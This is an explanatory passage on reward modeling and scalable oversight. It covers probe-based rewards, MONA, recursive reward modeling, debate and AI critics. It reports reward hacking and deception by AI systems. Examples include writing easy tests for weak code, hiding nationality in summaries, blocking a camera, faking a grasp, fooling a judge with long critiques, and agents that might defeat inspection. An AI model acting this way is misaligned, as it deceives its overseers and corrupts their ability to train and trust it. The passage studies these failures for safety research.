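Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used interpretability to produce the reward itself. Their aim was to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The method has four steps:

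1. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, Gemma reconsiders it separately and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction dealt with the problem. Their estimate, multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, is the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma to earn more of this reward.

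Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger AI model, produced the labels for training the probes by searching the web to check claims. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the trained probes cost about $3,800, while the team estimated that using Gemini would have cost $344,000.

The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims after training. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. For each retraction or correction, the system generated 32 candidates and kept the one the probes rated best.

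Much of the benefit did not depend on reinforcement learning. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. In the trained system, the probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and Gemma handled 42% of those badly. The trained Gemma did not improve by making fewer claims, and its results on standard tests barely changed. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any systematic mistake in its labels could have affected both training and evaluation. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

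The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text, so the Gemma in training could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own internals. It could still have learned to write text that the probes wrongly scored highly, a form of over-optimization. Prasad and colleagues found that it learned the intended behavior instead, but they caution that more training might change this.

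*Features as Rewards* is evidence that internal activity can provide a useful training signal on one narrow task. It does not test Hubinger's idea that people can find a reward model's faults by inspecting it.

### Checking the agent

Under the narrow proposal, developers can inspect the agent after training and discard it if they find something wrong. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares this to a "mulligan", a second attempt at a golf shot. Developers can also inspect the agent throughout training and use the results as part of that training, which might stop a problem from developing.

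Hubinger thinks a check after training would plausibly catch an agent that had learned the wrong goal, such as the robot that pursues fast rolls for their own sake. He doubts it would catch a deceptive agent, one that behaves well in training so it can pursue something else later. Such an agent might defeat the check, and training on a check's results can make the check less reliable.

In some of Hubinger's other proposals, a capable AI system helps the overseer inspect the models, but in narrow reward modeling people do this without such help. Inner alignment therefore depends on whether a person with transparency tools can prevent deceptive or catastrophic behavior in either model. Hubinger suggests verifying simpler properties that would rule out such behavior, namely that the reward model performs no optimization and that the agent is myopic.

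A deceptive agent behaves well now to gain something later, so it must care about the future. If people could confirm that an agent cares only about the current step, they would not have to search for deception directly. Hubinger's overview does not explain how to confirm this and refers readers to an earlier essay.

Many tasks need an agent that plans ahead. For example, a robot has to crouch before it can flip, even though the crouch may earn no reward by itself. For such tasks, people would have to verify per-episode myopia instead. Hubinger thinks this could be much harder, because per-episode myopia may be a much less natural way for an agent to behave. Any sign of planning is a warning under per-step myopia, but under per-episode myopia inspectors have to accept planning and show that the agent never plans past the end of the episode.

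Restricting the method to tasks with per-step rewards would avoid this problem, but Hubinger calls that restriction a potentially serious limitation. It would also bring back the credit assignment problem, since someone would have to judge how promising each step is.

### Training for short horizons

Google DeepMind has tested agents trained in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare two objectives for choosing an action:

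- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the current reward plus the expected sum of later rewards.
- MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) maximizes the current reward plus an approval score.

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can thus learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks in which an early action sets up a later one.

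In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by tests not used in training.

In the second, the model had to summarize a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality in disguised form and used it to decide. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and its accuracy was about the best possible without that information.

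The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can earn the reward twice. Agents trained to consider only the next step didn't block the camera, while those trained with long horizons did. When the researchers made the approval score less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some intermediate horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

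Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, and the disguised use of nationality returned. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as code that simply lists the expected answers or a reply that flatters the user. An agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, so developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

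However, MONA would probably miss good strategies that no overseer understands in advance. The paper's example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough for now. Their two language-model experiments also had only two steps per episode, so they provide little evidence about performance on long tasks.

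MONA removes the reward for planning ahead, but this does not guarantee a myopic agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may have acquired a character that leads it to pursue multi-step hacks even though its reinforcement learning never encouraged them. Developers who train with MONA would still need a way to verify that the agent is myopic.

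## Tasks that people cannot judge unaided

The training loop, the inspections and MONA's approval scores all depend on a person who can tell good behavior from bad. When OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

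More comparisons from the same camera angle would probably not have helped with the grasping robot. The judgments were wrong, so even a perfect reward model would have learned the same mistake, whereas fresh judgments could have corrected the frozen reward models in Ibarz's experiments. The white lines worked because the developers had noticed the trick and knew what the judges were missing. Such a trick could go unnoticed in a task that nobody fully understands.

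Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised a broader objection in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a forum post announcing the 2018 paper. He argued that human judgment, like a machine-learning model, is known to be reliable only in a narrow range of conditions. A very intelligent AI that reshaped its user's surroundings to earn more reward could quickly push the user outside that range.

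Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the paper's scope. He wrote that anyone who relies on a human judge has to be confident that the judge has good aims, or at least that the judge notices when their own judgment is unreliable and asks for help. His team studied one agent and one user because they considered that the hardest technical part of alignment.

Dai did not think the two problems could be separated so cleanly. He imagined a user whose preferences make sense in familiar situations but are partly random elsewhere. An agent that faithfully followed those preferences in unfamiliar situations would count as aligned under a simple definition, but many people would find the result unacceptable. He would accept the paper's approach as practice on an easier problem, as long as its supporters said clearly that it was.

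This objection applies less to a narrow agent, because when the agent stays within a familiar task, the people judging it are mostly in familiar conditions too. But a halting rule detects only what is unfamiliar to the agent, so it can miss failures like that of the grasping robot, which fooled people in the same setting where it was trained.

### Whether narrow systems are useful enough

Even a narrow system that people can judge reliably may not be worth building. Hubinger writes that whether narrow systems could compete depends on how feasible truly general systems are in practice and how much the economy needs them.

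He refers readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues for specialized systems. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, and that some of these could develop new services. People could then get a very wide range of capabilities without building a single general agent that pursues its own goals.

As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems are general-purpose models, and people use the same model to write, program and do research. Companies can still divide a model's work into bounded services, as Drexler proposed, but they usually don't need to train a separate system for each one.

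Developers now use learned rewards for single tasks when training these general models. Prasad's team, for example, used one to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think that AI judges could become the main source of rewards for tasks without answer keys, because one judge can assess many kinds of behavior. Hubinger's halting rule is hard to apply to a model trained this way, because its developers want it to handle requests they did not foresee.

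### Recursive reward modeling

Some work is too technical for a person to judge, such as machine code, and some has effects that appear only much later, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 AXRP podcast interview, Leike said that ordinary human feedback will not scale to very capable systems because it assumes that people understand in detail what a system is doing.

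The 2018 paper's answer is recursive reward modeling, which works as follows:

1. The user trains agent 1 by ordinary reward modeling, on a task the user can judge directly.
2. Agent 1 helps the user judge the behavior of agent 2. A reward model learns from these assisted judgments, and agent 2 trains on its scores.
3. The process repeats, with agent *k* − 1 helping the user judge agent *k*.

The helper might summarize a large amount of material, supply background information, solve part of the problem or interpret the next agent's internals. Its task is to help evaluate that agent, which is different from the agent's own task.

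Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Direct feedback would be slow and expensive, because the user would have to read every novel in full. Instead, the user first trains helpers to summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks covers one aspect of the book and produces much less text than a novel, and most educated people could do it, so the user can judge the helpers' work directly. The user then compares two of the agent's novels using the helpers' reports, and the comparison trains the agent's reward model.

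The helpers have to cover everything the user cares about. If none of them checks whether the plot is original, for instance, the novelist has no reason to avoid copying one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide an evaluation while another points out what the division omits.

In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike said he expected human experts to choose the divisions at first. For a computer chip, an expert might ask for one report on speed and another on heat. He guessed that three to five levels of helpers would be enough for many tasks, and that agents would propose the divisions only much later.

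### Proposers and critics

The 2018 paper also describes the scheme in the language of logic. Ordinary reward modeling resembles the search for an *x* that makes a statement φ(*x*) true, where *x* is the agent's behavior and φ is the user's verdict on it. With one helper, the statement becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*)

or "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, φ(*x*, *y*) is true."

Leike explained this in the comments on Vika's post. One agent proposes a plan *x*, and a critic responds with the most serious weakness *y* it can find. The user decides whether *y* is a real weakness and whether the plan is still acceptable. If the plan is acceptable, φ(*x*, *y*) is true and the proposer wins. Otherwise the critic wins. The proposer can therefore be sure of winning only if there is a plan *x* such that, for every weakness *y*, φ(*x*, *y*) is true. Each further level of help adds another "there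 is" or "for every" to this condition.

Mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about in this form, which Leike and colleagues take as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the reasoning holds only for perfect players, and Paul Christiano called the analogy loose because a trained agent does not find the best possible move. A plan can pass because the critic missed its flaw or because the user did not understand the objection.

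### Simpler helpers and accumulating errors

The recursion works only if each helper has a simpler task in a narrower domain than the agent it helps to judge. This assumes that judging is easier than doing. If checking a research paper takes as much skill as writing it, the user needs a reviewer as capable as the author and still has no way to judge the reviewer.

The scheme also needs a bottom level where people can judge the work themselves. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that moral philosophy might not have one. A helper could report whether a book on ethics is new or interesting, but he did not know how anyone would check whether it changes people's values in the right direction.

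It is unclear whether errors grow from one level to the next. For example, an agent that overlooks contradictions when it summarizes plots would lead the user to reward novels that contain them. If the agent that writes the novels later helped to judge a larger task, it might pass on the fault. Leike and colleagues hope that ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could reduce errors at each level. If errors stay bounded and each step of reward modeling produces an aligned agent, then every agent in the chain is aligned, by induction.

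Leike said in 2019 that the recursion was "only in the idea stage" and that his team had done little work on accumulating errors. A good test needs a task that is too hard for people to judge unaided but easy enough for existing AI. He considered having an amateur judge chess positions while a helper colored the threatened squares, but thought simpler experiments could teach the same lessons.

### Iterated amplification and what the recursion changes

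Recursive reward modeling is a form of iterated amplification, a more general training scheme that Christiano had developed. In the comments on Vika's post, he described iterated amplification as alternating between two procedures. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by dividing a task into pieces and having the agent work on each one. Distillation uses the more capable agent to train a faster one, which is then amplified in the next round.

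In recursive reward modeling, the user and the helper together form the amplified system, and reward modeling is the distillation step. If amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, and the amplified system is always smart enough to oversee the agent it trains, the final agent should be aligned. Christiano liked this division because each half looks easier than the whole problem, although he expected nearly all the difficulty to be in one of them.

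Hubinger describes the recursive version as reward modeling without the restriction to narrow tasks. In his version, the current model also helps people with inspection, unlike in the narrow version, and training penalizes any deceptive or catastrophic behavior they find. The recursive version should also be more useful, since its agents can consider ideas no human would have and learn long-term strategies.

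These same strengths make it riskier. If the reward covers more than the current step, people would have to verify per-episode myopia or, if that is too difficult, find some other property that rules out deception. Agents that care about later results might also have different goals for the final output and compete to influence it. Hubinger thinks this competition could make the system less safe and less useful.

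### Experiments with one level of help

Most experiments on AI-assisted judgment stop after one level, in which an AI system helps people evaluate something. They don't use the assisted judgments to train another agent.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When summaries were written to mislead, people with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they still seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out. The models learned to critique by imitating human critiques, not by reward modeling.

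Two years later, OpenAI trained critics with human feedback and reinforcement learning, much as a user would train agent 1. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred the critics' comments on faulty code to human comments 63% of the time. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

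Finding more flaws does not necessarily make a person's final verdict more accurate. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly in *Human-AI Complementarity* by having raters judge whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually correct. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

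The researchers then gave separate groups of raters nine kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Only one kind clearly raised average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and quotations from web pages but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. When raters saw the reasoning and verdict as well, they did much better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged incorrectly.

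Overall accuracy was 91.3% when majority votes of evidence-assisted raters settled these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts settled the rest, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice and its unaided accuracy was higher. Evidence no longer improved the raters' judgments, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

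Two studies from 2026 found the same weakness on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw an AI model's top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right but did not improve significantly on those it got wrong. When the model's suggestion was incorrect, they still adopted it 61% of the time.

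The larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, covering tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Without help, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. The groups and the model often got different questions wrong, so a method that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have been right 78.0% of the time.

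One kind of help offered three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the question into smaller parts. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes:

| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

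Splitting a question into parts resembles how recursive reward modeling divides an evaluation, but in practice the AI usually filled in the parts itself. On one set of questions about culture, it answered 96% of them in advance, so people mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational and cannot show that the help caused the differences. If a helper shares the faults of the agent it helps to judge, assisted feedback could reward those faults.

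Debate gave better results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and non-experts chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The human experiments involved 507 people in total.

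Accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested disputed factual claims, also found that debate worked better than a single adviser. Its human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the best AI judges, which were told to adopt human-like personas.

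Jain's team tested a one-round debate as one of its nine kinds of help, and it did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the assistant was right on only about 60% of those sentences, so it could do little to help the raters. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Experiments with the recursion

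*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) may be the closest anyone has come to building the full scheme. Software cut a novel into short passages, and a language model summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the comparisons trained a reward model. People judged a higher-level summary by reading the summaries it was made from instead of the book.

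The team reached a depth of three with books of hundreds of thousands of words. They estimated that collecting data from people who had read the entire book would have cost over 50 times as much per example. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones, but many left out important details or missed the broader context. Part of the reason may be that neither the model nor its judge had access to events missing from the lower summaries.

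In this experiment, each round of training changed the lower-level summaries, so the model's input at higher levels differed from its training data. Wu and colleagues did not systematically measure how much this hurt the summaries, but more training at the lowest level generally improved summaries one level up. The same model worked at every level, and a fixed rule divided the books, but few other tasks can be divided so easily.

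*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested deeper levels of criticism without using reward modeling to train the helpers. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, critiqued pairs of other people's answers, critiqued pairs of those critiques, and then went one level further. On school mathematics, their accuracy rose with each level, from 66.3% to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8%. Much of this gain came from combining more people's work, since a majority vote reached 85.9% with about as much total effort as the final level.

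When AI models wrote the answers and critiques, the first level of criticism helped people a great deal. Accuracy at the third level was 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points lower than at the second in three of four tests, and higher in the fourth. AI models working without people gained little from criticism in most cases.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one language model as both a proposer, which wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solutions were wrong. A weaker AI model judged the solutions, and training never used the correct answers. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers.

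An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the proposer answer the critic made up for this. This is some evidence that more rounds of argument can compensate for a weaker judge. But the experiment had no human judges, and the critic was not a simpler agent trained beforehand.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer text. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which left the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw. A trained helper can learn to mislead the judge just as an agent can, so people who rely on helpers need a way to check them too.
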